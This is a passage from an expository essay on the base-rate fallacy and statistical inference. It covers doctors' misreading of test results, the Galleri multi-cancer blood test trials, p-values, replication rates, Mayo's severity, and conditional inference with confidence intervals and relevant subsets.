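In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys published *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, a short study of whether doctors could do this calculation. They asked 20 medical students, 20 junior doctors and 20 senior doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. The question was how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, if you know nothing about their symptoms. Among 1,000 people there will be one with the disease and about 50 false positives, so the answer is about 2%, even if the test never misses a case. Only 11 of the 60 got this right, while 27 gave the most common answer, 95%.

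These 27 people had apparently mistaken the test's specificity for its positive predictive value. The wording may have contributed, since 95% would be the correct answer if "a false-positive rate of 5%" meant that 5% of *positive results* are false. But a doctor who interprets the phrase that way in laboratory reports will mislead patients just as badly.

The results had hardly changed 36 years later. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues put the same question to 61 doctors and students at a Boston hospital (*Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, 2014). Fourteen answered correctly, and 27 said 95%.

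People do better with *natural frequencies*, which are counts like those in the table above. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors four diagnostic problems, two as percentages and two as counts. The doctors solved 10% of the problems given as percentages and 46% of those given as counts. Counts make the problem easier because they already include the base rate. Someone who knows that there are 90 true positives and 495 false ones only has to divide 90 by 585. Counts wouldn't help much if they left out how many people are sick, as in "the test is positive for 90 in 100 sick people and 5 in 100 healthy ones".

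More people find the right answer when given counts instead of percentages, but most still get it wrong. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 226 performance estimates from 35 articles. On average, about 4% of people found the right answer from percentages and about 24% from counts.

### A blood test for many cancers

Most screening is for conditions that few of the people screened have, so a false-positive rate of 5% would be a serious problem. Galleri, a blood test from the American company GRAIL, has a much lower rate. It detects chemical patterns that tumours leave on fragments of DNA in the blood, and predicts where the cancer is.

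The largest trial of Galleri is NHS-Galleri, which GRAIL funded (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*). The researchers randomly divided 142,250 people in England, aged 50 to 77, into two halves and invited everyone to give blood at three annual visits. They tested the samples from one half and stored those from the other. People with a positive result went to hospital for further investigation through the National Health Service's usual urgent referrals.

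*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the test's results were right, counting a positive result as correct if England's cancer registry recorded a new cancer within about 12 months.

| Round | Tests | Positive results | Correct positives | Positive predictive value | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70,325 | 722 | 419 | 58.0% | 99.56% | 37.2% |
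| Second | 64,498 | 518 | 261 | 50.4% | 99.60% | 27.1% |
| Third | 62,323 | 561 | 257 | 45.8% | 99.50% | 26.7% |
| All | 197,146 | 1,801 | 937 | 52.0% | 99.55% | 30.7% |

A positive result was therefore wrong almost half the time, although the false-positive rate was only 0.45%. NHS-Galleri's published summary for participants reports that the test gave a false alarm less than 0.5% of the time and that around half of the people with a positive result had cancer. A participant who noticed only the first figure might easily conclude that a positive result meant a 99.5% chance of cancer.

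Still, 52% is high for a condition that only about 1.5% of participants turned out to have, especially as the test missed more than two thirds of the cancers. It is high because the test had a low false-positive rate. Its positive likelihood ratio was 69, compared with 18 for the clinic's test. If the false-positive rate had been 5% and the sensitivity the same, only about 9% of the positives would have been correct.

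A negative result reduced a typical participant's risk of being diagnosed with cancer in the following year only from about 1.5% to 1.1%. Negative results were correct much more often than positive ones, at 98.9%, but about 98.5% of all participants had no cancer diagnosis in that year. The researchers therefore warn against treating a negative result as an all-clear.

The other large study, PATHFINDER 2, took place at 32 sites in the United States and Canada and had no comparison group. Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test*, analysed data from 32,007 people aged 50 or over who had no suspected cancer. Of the 287 who tested positive, 173 had cancer, a positive predictive value of 60.3%. The specificity was 99.64% and the sensitivity 39.3%. These figures are close to those from the first round in England, which is reassuring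 because the two studies took place in different health systems and determined who had cancer in different ways.

A test can give mostly correct positives and still not help patients. The NHS-Galleri trial's main aim was to reduce diagnoses of advanced cancer (stages III and IV) in 12 types of cancer, but it did not. Sasieni and colleagues counted 706 people with such a diagnosis in the tested group and 688 in the other. The tested group had fewer stage IV cancers but more at stage III, and longer follow-up may show whether this affects survival. According to McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?*, a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) split over the test, and one member changed his vote twice.

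### How anyone knows a test's error rate

To count a test's errors, researchers need a more accurate way to find out who has the condition, called a *reference standard*. For cancer, this usually means examining tissue from the suspected tumour. An FDA advisory panel agreed that trials of blood tests for cancer must check whether people have the disease when they test negative as well as when they test positive. Otherwise, researchers would not know how many cases the test had missed.

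Negative results are harder to check. In the first round of NHS-Galleri, 69,603 people tested negative, and doctors could hardly scan and biopsy all of them. In both studies, researchers instead waited about a year and counted any cancer diagnosed in that time as one the test had missed. Nabavizadeh and colleagues call the resulting measure *episode sensitivity* and warn against comparing it with figures from studies in which researchers knew from the start who had cancer. A tumour that began to grow a month after the blood sample counts as a miss if it was diagnosed within the year, although there was nothing to detect. A negative result also counts as correct if a tumour was present but stayed hidden for two years.

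The time limit affects the positives too. Of the 303 people with false positives in the first round in England, 54 (about 18%) received a cancer diagnosis during the next two rounds. Ordinary participants had roughly a 3% chance of a diagnosis over two years. In 44 of the 54, the cancer was in a place the original test had predicted. If we count those 44 results as correct, the positive predictive value for the first round rises from 58% to 64%.

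The share of positive results that are wrong also depends on how the condition is defined. England's registry records new cancers but not old ones that have come back, so Neal and colleagues at first counted a positive result from a returning cancer as a false alarm. A specialist then checked the medical records of people who had tested positive and had previously had cancer. Counting the returning cancers as correct results raised the share of first-round positives that were correct from 58.0% to 60.4%, almost the same as in PATHFINDER 2, which had counted returning cancers from the beginning.

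These corrections amount to a few percentage points, and the researchers could make them because they had data on thousands of finished cases. The base rate also came from a count, since a cancer diagnosis followed 3,051 of the 197,146 tests. Nobody has a register of past civilisations that would supply such a figure for the doomsday argument. From 1,801 positive results, Neal and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 49.7% to 54.3% for the overall positive predictive value.

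### Taking the test again

A clinic can check an uncertain result by repeating the test. Suppose all 585 people who tested positive at the clinic with the 1% base rate take it again. If the errors are independent, 81 of the 90 sick people (90%) and about 25 of the 495 healthy people (5%) will test positive a second time. About 77% of the people with two positive results will therefore have the condition, up from 15% after one positive result. However, a clinic that required two positives would miss 19 of the original 100 sick people, rather than 10.

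Errors in the two rounds of testing are plausibly independent if false positives come from accidents such as mislabelled samples. But false positives may instead come from something lasting about the patient, such as a harmless protein that triggers the test. If the test gives each person the same result every time, the second round will produce the same 585 positives, and still only 15% of them will be correct.

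Even a little of this dependence makes a second positive result much less reliable. Suppose that 99 of the 495 false positives have a lasting cause and the other 396 are accidents. On the second test, all 99 will test positive again, along with about 16 of the other 396. If 81 sick people also test positive twice, as before, only about 41% of the double positives will be correct.

Some evidence suggests that Galleri's false alarms can have lasting causes. *Case Report*, a review of patient records from one institution in the first PATHFINDER study, describes 15 people who tested positive but had no cancer diagnosis. Six of them had monoclonal B-cell lymphocytosis, a blood condition that can precede leukaemia. The sample is small, but the condition doesn't usually go away quickly, so a second blood test might well have been positive for the same six people. A scan or biopsy is a better check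 because its errors mostly have different causes, but it is also more of a burden. In PATHFINDER 2, 213 of the 290 people whom doctors investigated after a positive result had at least one invasive procedure.

### Error rates that differ between patients

The 10,000-person example changed the base rate but kept the sensitivity and specificity fixed. In practice, all three can change together. Galleri's sensitivity across the three rounds in England was 89% for cancers of the liver and bile duct but 2.5% for melanoma, so its overall sensitivity depends on which cancers the people tested have.

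The chance that a positive result is wrong also depends on whether the people tested have taken the test before. In NHS-Galleri, the positive predictive value fell from 58% to 46% over the three rounds, mainly because the sensitivity fell. The share of participants diagnosed with cancer in the year after each round stayed at around 1.5%. Neal and colleagues suggest that the first round had found many of the cancers that were easy to detect, leaving later rounds with new cancers and ones that the test or the doctors had missed.

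The formula can be misleading with the wrong inputs, such as an average false-positive rate applied to every age group. The test detected cancer in 0.18% of tests on people in their fifties and 0.78% of tests on people in their seventies. Combining these rates with the average false-positive rate of 0.45% would imply that about 29% of positives were correct in the younger group and 64% in the older one. But the false-positive rate also rose with age, from 0.18% to 0.76%, for reasons that remain unclear. Because both rates rose by a similar proportion, about half of the positives were correct in each group.

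Jackson, Virdee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Implications of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Testing*, counted 533 cancers among 5,461 people (9.8%) in SYMPLIFY, a study of the same blood test in patients with symptoms whom doctors had already referred for investigation. The count includes two years of registry data. The original SYMPLIFY analysis found a sensitivity of 66.3%, about twice as high as in NHS-Galleri, presumably because cancers that cause symptoms are often more advanced. The specificity was 98.4%, so the false-positive rate was more than three times as high as in people without symptoms. A doctor interpreting a positive result in such a patient would therefore need the sensitivity and specificity from similar patients, as well as the base rate.

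## What does a p-value say about a single finding?

Researchers calculate a p-value on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't also be the probability that the hypothesis is true. A researcher who concludes from a p-value of 0.05 that there is a 5% chance the finding is false makes the same mistake as the Harvard doctors who took a false-positive rate of 5% to mean that a positive result was 95% likely to be right.

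The coin that came up heads nine times out of ten gave a p-value of about 0.021. That p-value is the same wherever the coin came from, but the probability that the coin is fair depends on its source. Suppose the coin is either fair or a trick coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Nine heads out of ten are about 40 times as probable with the trick coin. If the coin came from a bank, where perhaps one coin in 10,000 is a trick coin, it is still more than 99% likely to be fair. If it came from a magician's drawer in which a quarter of the coins are trick coins, it is only about 7% likely to be fair.

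We can also calculate a p-value for our birth rank. If 1.2 trillion people will ever live, only 5% of them have a birth rank of 60 billion or lower. Given SSA, our rank of about 60 billion therefore has a p-value of 0.05 on the hypothesis that the total is 1.2 trillion. It doesn't follow that this hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true. The Carter–Leslie argument doesn't rely on that inference, because it starts from prior probabilities for the possible totals.

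### Fisher and Neyman on what the number is for

The significance level and the p-value are easy to confuse because researchers compare one with the other. The significance level is part of the rule, while the p-value is calculated from the data and varies between experiments. If a researcher tests at the 0.05 level and gets a p-value of 0.003, her rule's false-positive rate is still 5%, not 0.3%, because she would also have rejected the null hypothesis if the p-value had been 0.04.

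Fisher and Neyman disagreed about which of these numbers matters. Spanos (2010) recounts in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?* that Fisher took a small p-value as a sign that the data conflict with the null hypothesis, while Neyman wanted a rule of behaviour for accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Under such a rule, p-values of 0.049 and 0.0001 both lead to rejection, and the same 5% applies to both. Fisher would see them as very different results. Spanos thinks neither man gave a satisfactory account of when data are evidence for a hypothesis.

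Researchers often combine the two approaches by reporting a p-value of 0.049 as "p < 0.05". *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) calls this "an egregious mistake", because "p < 0.05" also covers much stronger results.

### A thousand hypotheses

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, and 100 of the effects they are looking for are real. Their tests have a power of 80% and a significance level of 5%. They will detect 80 of the real effects and wrongly reject 45 (5%) of the 900 true null hypotheses. Of the 125 significant findings, 45 (36%) are false. The positive predictive value of a diagnostic test is calculated the same way.

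*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) recommends dividing the power by the false-positive rate, which here gives 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. A significant result multiplies the odds that an effect is real by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9. If the power were only 20%, the ratio would be 4. There would then be 20 true findings and 45 false ones, so 69% of the findings would be false, even though the significance level is the same.

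The 36% is an average over all the significant findings, and it conceals large differences between them. Suppose that the data follow a normal distribution and that all the real effects are equally large. The expected numbers are then:

| p-value | Real effects | True null hypotheses | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 31.2 | 0.9 | 3% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 27.7 | 8.1 | 23% |
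| 0.01 to 0.04 | 18.3 | 27.0 | 60% |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 77% |
| All significant findings | 80 | 45 | 36% |

A researcher who knew all this and got a p-value of 0.045 should put the chance that her finding is false at 77%, the error rate among findings like hers, rather than at 5% or 36%.

### A lower limit on the probability of the null hypothesis

Researchers rarely know how many of the effects they test are real, or how large those effects are. Sellke and colleagues therefore asked how low the probability of the null hypothesis could be, given a particular p-value.

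When the null hypothesis is true, all p-values are equally likely, so 1% of them fall between 0.04 and 0.05. When there is a real effect, small p-values are more common, but with normal data at most 3.7% fall in that range, whatever the size of the effect. If the effect is large, most p-values are much smaller than 0.04. When it is large enough to give the test a power of 98%, only about 0.5% of p-values fall between 0.04 and 0.05, so a p-value of 0.045 would favour the null hypothesis over an effect of that size.

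To get a general formula, Sellke and colleagues assumed that the p-values from real effects follow a curve of the form ξp^(ξ − 1), where ξ is between 0 and 1. The closer ξ is to 0, the more the p-values pile up near zero. For any observed p-value below about 0.37, they found the curve least favourable to the null hypothesis, which has ξ = −1/ln(p). Even with that curve, the data multiply the odds in favour of the null hypothesis by

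−e × p × ln(p)

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.05 this is 0.407. If the odds were even beforehand, they are now at least 0.407 to 1, so the null hypothesis still has a probability of at least 0.407 / 1.407, or about 29%.

| p-value | Minimum probability of the null, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 79% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 53% |
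| 0.005 | 7% | 39% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 14% |

These limits depend on the assumed family of curves. If all the real effects have the same size, as in the 1,000-hypothesis example, the probability of the null hypothesis can fall below the limit. In that example, a p-value of exactly 0.001 leaves the null hypothesis with a probability of about 8%, while the formula gives a minimum of 14%. For normal data and real effects of any sizes, the limit at p = 0.05 and even odds is 23%, not much lower than the formula's 29%. Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is biased against the null hypothesis, since it assumes the worst case for it. In their simulations of drug trials, where half the drugs did nothing, those drugs typically produced close to half of the results with a p-value near 0.05.

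The formula also applies only to a precise null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect, or at most a negligible one. The answer is very different if we ask only whether the drug helps or harms. If we treat all sizes of effect in both directions as equally likely beforehand, p = 0.05 leaves only a 2.5% chance that the true effect is in the opposite direction to the estimate. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) analyses 178 results from placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before a drug's approval. A result that was only just significant had a similar chance, about 3%, of being in the wrong direction. So somebody who takes 5% as the chance of being wrong about the direction may not be far off, but only because these drugs had already passed earlier trials.

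### What happens when researchers repeat a study

Researchers can check a significant finding by repeating the study, but even a true finding may fail this check. Suppose a result was only just significant and the true effect is exactly as large as the estimate. If researchers repeat the study with the same number of participants, the new estimate is as likely to be smaller as larger, so the result has only a 50% chance of being significant again.

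In practice, the chance is usually lower because just-significant results tend to be lucky overestimates, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, measured it using 23,747 results of randomized trials from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews. Each estimate is the true effect plus random error of roughly known size, so they could work out how widely the true effects vary. They found that a just-significant estimate overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7 on average. They estimated the median power at 13%, so half of the trials had at most a 13% chance of a significant result.

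Results with smaller p-values are more likely to be significant again when the trial is repeated, but not as likely as one might expect. For a p-value of 0.001, the Cochrane data give a 64% chance that a repeat will be significant, according to *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (2025). A formula that in effect treats all effect sizes as equally likely beforehand gives 83%.

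*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) gives similar estimates for three collections of studies. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 had a 25% chance of being significant again, in the same direction, if the study was repeated with the same sample size. The chance was 22% in psychology and 10% for social-science experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*. To reach an 80% chance in economics, a finding needed a p-value below 0.00006. Vu and Faridani argue that selective publication can't explain these low figures, because choosing papers by their p-values changes how many findings with p = 0.05 get published but not what proportion of them would replicate.

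Researchers had already repeated many of these studies, so Vu and Faridani could check their method. For 70 of the findings, traders in prediction markets had also bet on the outcome. Their method, which used only the original results and the planned sample sizes, was very slightly more accurate than the markets.

A newer and larger replication project was part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The whole programme involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's press release *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The researchers selected papers at random but could repeat only the studies for which they had the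 resources and expertise. Reviewers approved the plans in advance, and most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size.

The replications gave a significant result in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55%. The rate was 49% when each paper was counted equally. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Thirteen different criteria for success gave rates from 29% to 75%.

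Some of the other 45% of the claims may also have been true. Suppose a replication of a false claim has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the original direction. If the replications detected every true effect, 151 successes would imply that about 54% of the claims were true. But many true effects are probably smaller than the original studies reported, so replications can miss them. If the replications detected only 70% of true effects, about 78% of the claims were true.

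Vu and Faridani estimated the chance that a finding with p = 0.05 comes from a "near-null" effect, one so small that a study of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it. In experimental economics, this chance was 16%. A successful replication of the same size would reduce it to 2%, but a failed one would raise it only to 21%, because real effects often fail to replicate. In the *Science* and *Nature* collection, the chance before any replication was 76%. This figure is rough because the collection contained only 21 studies, but it is much higher than the 16% in experimental economics for the same p-value.

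### Estimating the errors from many tests at once

When researchers run many tests, they can use the results to estimate how many findings are false. Geneticists, for example, may test thousands of genes for a link to a disease in one study. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a way to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of rejections that are false.

To limit this rate to 10% in 1,000 tests, a researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. She compares the smallest with 0.0001, the second smallest with 0.0002, and so on up to 0.1. She finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. If every null hypothesis were true, about five of the 1,000 p-values would fall below a cut-off of 0.005 by chance. So if 50 fall below it, at most about 10% of them should be false alarms.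 In the example with 100 real effects, the method would typically reject about 56 null hypotheses, of which about five would be true. The guarantee holds for independent tests and applies to the list of rejections as a whole, so findings near the bottom of the list are less reliable than those at the top.

Bradley Efron's *local false discovery rate* estimates, for each finding, the proportion of true null hypotheses among results with about the same value. In the example, a researcher who didn't know that 900 null hypotheses were true could estimate the number by counting p-values above 0.5, because half of all true null hypotheses produce them and real effects rarely do. She would find about 452 and double this to get 904. About 1% of these null hypotheses, or nine, should have p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. If she sees 12 p-values in that range, about three quarters are probably false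 alarms. With so few results the estimate is rough, so in practice statisticians fit a smooth curve to all the results.

This comes close to what people want to learn from a p-value, and it uses no prior from outside the data. But it treats each finding as a typical member of the collection. If one of the 1,000 genes already has a known role in the disease, the local rate for an average gene with the same p-value will probably overstate the chance that this gene is a false positive.

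### Is a hypothesis a draw from an urn?

The philosopher Colin Howson thought that examples like the question put to the Harvard doctors showed that conventional statistical testing is "demonstrably unsound". Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reconstructs his argument with an equally rare disease and a test that is wrong for 5% of sick people and 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, we should apparently reject the hypothesis that the person is healthy, because a healthy person would be very unlikely to test positive. Yet, as before, the person has only about a 2% chance of having the disease.

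Mayo and Spanos reply that no competent statistician would use a significance test here. Whether a randomly chosen person is ill is an event with a known frequency, and Bayes' theorem gives its probability. Significance tests are for hypotheses about some fixed but unknown feature of the process that produced the data, such as whether a drug works. The drug's effect was not drawn at random from a population of effects, so in their view it has no base rate. Dethier found that Fisher, Neyman and Pearson all made a distinction of this kind in their writings. Pearson recalled that he and Neyman left out prior probabilities because they could rarely attach reliable numbers to them.

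This answers the charge that significance tests commit the base-rate fallacy, but someone with a p-value of 0.05 still doesn't know whether to believe the finding. The philosopher Peter Achinstein could not see how passing a severe test gives us a good reason to believe a hypothesis if we refuse to say how probable it is.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, answers that we should ask how well a test has probed a claim, which is different from how probable the claim is. The *severity* with which a claim passes a test is the probability that the test would have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. Suppose a trial estimates that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, with a p-value of 0.05. If the drug did nothing, the estimate would have been lower 97.5% of the time, so the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure at all passes with a severity of 97.5%. The severity is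 about 84% for the claim that the drug lowers it by more than 2.5 points, and only 50% for the claim of more than 5 points. A researcher who looked at severity would therefore be less likely to trust the inflated estimates that van Zwet and colleagues found.

Severity is also useful when a result isn't significant. In an example from Spanos, 50.3% of 2,000 babies are boys, which gives a p-value of 0.394 against the hypothesis that boys are at most half of all births. This doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. By Spanos's calculation, the claim that boys are at most 51.7% of births passes with a severity of 90%, so the data count against shares much above that. (He then describes the result as evidence that the share is *at least* 51.7%, which is the wrong way round.)

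Mayo insists that severity requires both a low error rate over many uses and a test capable of finding the particular error in question. The researcher who measured five outcomes of a useless treatment and reported only the strongest had about a 23% chance of a significant result. A claim of an effect found this way has therefore passed with a severity of only about 77%, whatever the reported p-value. The second requirement seems to be the most useful part of Mayo's account, because it directs attention to what the researcher did.

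But severity doesn't measure how often claims like this are wrong. In the 1,000-hypothesis example, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 can pass with a severity of 97.5%, yet nearly 80% of such findings are false. A health service deciding which findings to act on would need to know how many are false.

Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, deny that such proportions are relevant to evaluating tests, and say that they distract from the evidence. *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014) raises a related objection to Achinstein's reasoning that if some percentage of the hypotheses in a pool are true and someone picks one at random, the probability that it is true equals that percentage. But scientists don't pick their hypotheses at random, and there are many pools to choose from. An economics experiment published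 in *Science* might belong with Vu and Faridani's economics studies, where the chance of a near-null effect was 16%, or with their *Science* and *Nature* studies, where it was 76%, although the experiment itself is the same in both cases.

Still, the pool does seem relevant to particular findings. Vu and Faridani treated every finding as a random draw from its field, and their forecasts predicted replications about as well as traders who could read the papers. So Howson and Achinstein are right that information about similar hypotheses can improve a judgement about this one. But Mayo and Spanos are also right that a significance test isn't meant to supply that information, and that a badly chosen pool can make the judgement worse.

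A Bayesian doesn't have to treat the pool as real either. The probabilist William Feller complained in 1950 that an engineer is concerned with one machine, not with an infinite population of machines it was drawn from. Gelman and Robert reply that a prior can express how uncertain we are about this machine. That avoids the imaginary population, but we still have to choose the prior.

Dethier adapts an example of Mayo's in which the choice of prior matters a great deal. Isaac is about to start his last year of school in a poor town where only one resident in 1,000 is ready for college. He passes a readiness test that has the same error rates as the disease test. If we use the town's rate as our prior, Isaac has only about a 2% chance of being ready, and there was hardly any point in his taking the test. Mayo thinks this is a reason to distrust the prior, and Dethier adds that where Americans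 live is often a proxy for their race. The town's rate is also a strange choice for Isaac because the residents include small children.

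## When does knowledge of the case override the average error rate?

One in 1,000 residents of Isaac's town is ready for college, but Isaac is in his last year of school, and the rate among final-year pupils is surely higher. Knowing more about a case can also make an average error rate the wrong one to use. A prisoner who finds flecks of red paint on the floor can't rely on the average error rate of guessing "blue", and the same problem can arise for people who use statistical tests and intervals.

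### A coin toss between two scales

In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, Cox (1958) imagined a researcher who tosses a coin to choose between a precise instrument and a crude one, and who knows which one she used. Suppose the instruments are scales, and she suspects that a packet is 10 grams too heavy. The null hypothesis is that its weight is correct. Both scales have normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 10 grams for the crude scale and 1 gram for the precise one. She wants a false-positive rate of 5%.

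The obvious method is to set a separate limit for each scale. Only 5% of readings are more than 1.64 standard deviations too high, so she rejects the null hypothesis if the crude scale reads more than 16.4 grams over the correct weight, or the precise scale more than 1.64 grams over.

Cox pointed out that another test is more powerful. It sets the limit for the precise scale at 5 grams, where the scale can still easily detect an extra 10 grams and almost never gives a false positive. The limit for the crude scale can then drop to 12.8 grams, which raises its false-positive rate to 10% but keeps the average over both scales at 5%.

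| | Crude scale | Precise scale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits: false-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Separate limits: power | 26% | nearly 100% | 63% |
| Best overall test: false-positive rate | 10% | nearly 0% | 5% |
| Best overall test: power | 39% | nearly 100% | 69% |

The second test is better by Neyman and Pearson's standard, because it has the same overall false-positive rate and more power. But suppose the coin picks the crude scale, and it reads 14 grams over. The second test rejects the null hypothesis, supposedly at the 5% level. Yet the researcher knows she used the crude scale, which gives a reading at least this high for about 8% of correct packets. If she accepted the 5% figure, she would be treating the reading as stronger evidence than it is, only because the coin could have landed the other way.

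Cox allowed that the second test might suit somebody who wanted a rule with certain long-run properties, although he doubted that it was sensible to want them. He thought the test was "surely no good" for learning from the data in hand. In *66 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2024), Mayo repeats a joke about a statistician who knows that her scale is right only half the time, but says her method is right 75% of the time because a coin toss could have given her a perfect scale instead.

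Cox proposed comparing the actual result only with possible results that match it on every feature that gives no information about the unknown value. The coin toss gives no information about the packet, so the researcher should calculate her error rates for the scale she used. Fisher called such a feature of the data an *ancillary statistic*, and calculating error rates separately for each of its values is a form of *conditional inference*.

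### Two readings of an unknown value

In Cox's example, the researcher learns from the coin how far to trust her result. A researcher can sometimes learn this from the readings themselves. Suppose an instrument's readings are equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the true value. A researcher takes two independent readings and claims that the true value lies between them. The claim is right if one reading is too high and the other too low. Each reading is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the claim is right half the time, whatever the true value is.

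Let d be the distance between the readings. If d is more than half a unit, the claim must be right, because two readings on the same side of the true value can't be that far apart.

If d is smaller, the lower reading is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 below the true value to 0.5 − d above it, since any higher value would put the upper reading out of range. This interval has length 1 − d. The claim is right only if the lower reading is between 0 and d below the true value, an interval of length d. The probability that the claim is right is therefore d/(1 − d).

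| Distance between the readings | How often the interval contains the true value |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 67% |
| More than 0.5 | 100% |

The claim is right for every pair of readings more than half a unit apart, which is a quarter of all pairs. It is also right for a third of the remaining pairs, so it is right exactly 50% of the time overall. But anyone who has seen the readings knows how far apart they are, and for most distances the 50% figure is badly wrong. The length of the interval is also misleading, because the interval is shortest when it is least likely to contain the true value.

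*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a lost submersible. It is 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch at its midpoint, and two bubbles rise from random points along its length. If the bubbles are half a metre apart, the interval between them contains the hatch only about 5% of the time.

A statistician can improve this interval by cutting off impossible locations when the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart. The result is the best 50% interval by Neyman's criterion, because it includes wrong locations less often than other 50% intervals do. Yet Morey and colleagues point out that it can place the hatch between 1 and 1.5 metres along a line for two very different pairs of bubbles. If the bubbles were at 1 and 1.5 metres, an interval like this is right 5% of the time. If they were at −3.5 and 6 metres, it is certainly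 right. A rescuer who knew only the interval and the 50% figure couldn't tell which pair had produced it.

The rescuers have a better option. The hatch must be within 5 metres of both bubbles, which leaves a stretch of 10 − d metres, where d is the distance between the bubbles in metres. The middle half of that stretch contains the hatch 50% of the time for every value of d. A Bayesian would reach the same interval by treating all locations as equally likely beforehand, but the interval's 50% rate doesn't depend on that assumption. It is worse than the other interval by Neyman's criterion, because it includes wrong locations more often on average.

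### Groups that change the odds

Fisher (1958), in *The Nature of Probability*, gave three conditions for stating a probability about a particular case. There must be a well-defined set of cases in which we can measure proportions, the case must belong to it, and we must be unable to recognise any *relevant subset*, meaning a smaller group that includes the case and has a different proportion.

He illustrated this with a gambler who bets on throwing a one. Throws made on Fridays are a recognisable group, but ones are no more common on Fridays, so the group isn't relevant. Throws that land on an odd number are highly relevant, since a third of them are ones, but nobody can recognise them before the die lands. Now suppose a friend who can foresee the future nudges the gambler when a one is coming, and a third of the throws with a nudge are ones. These throws are both recognisable and relevant,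 so after a nudge the gambler should use a probability of one third. If the friend turns out to have no gift, the probability goes back to one sixth. The one-sixth probability therefore depends partly on what the gambler doesn't know.

In 1959 the statistician Robert Buehler made the idea precise with a betting game. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) applies the game to a problem in physics. Peter measures a quantity that can't be negative, such as the mass of a particle, but measurement error can make his reading negative. The errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. After each experiment he adds 1.64 to the reading and announces that the true value is no higher than the total. He is right in 95% of experiments, whatever the true value is.

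Paula knows only what Peter knows, and she may bet against any of his announcements at odds of 19 to 1, which are fair for a statement with a 5% chance of being wrong. She bets whenever the reading is below −1.64 and wins every time, because Peter is then announcing that the quantity is less than zero. She would also make money by betting whenever the reading is below zero, since at least 10% of those announcements are wrong.

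Buehler called a group of possible results relevant if the rule's success rate within it differs from the advertised rate by at least some fixed amount, always in the same direction, *whatever the true value is*. Without that last requirement, a group could make Peter less reliable for some true values and more reliable for others, and Paula, who doesn't know the true value, wouldn't know which way to bet. Relevant groups can be hard to find. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) examines a method for which the obvious groups, those with high or low values of one statistic, don't meet the requirement for every true value. A group that combines extremely low and very high values apparently can.

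Fisher believed that relevant groups could not arise if a statistician had no prior knowledge of the unknown value and used all the information in the data. Zabell (1992) recounts in *Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* that Fisher's example was the interval based on Student's t, a standard method for estimating an average from a small sample. In 1963 Buehler and A. P. Feddersen proved him wrong about this method. Morey and colleagues note that wider t intervals contain the true value more often than narrower ones.

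In other problems, the average rate does apply to the individual interval. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, treat a confidence level as the price of a bet on one interval. The price is safe if nobody with the same data and model could find a better one and use it to make a riskless profit in a betting market. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, no relevant group exists if the statistician calculates the confidence level from all the information in the data. For example, there is no relevant group for a single reading with normal errors of known size if the unknown quantity could have any value. Peter's case differs because he knows that the quantity can't be negative and his rule ignores this.

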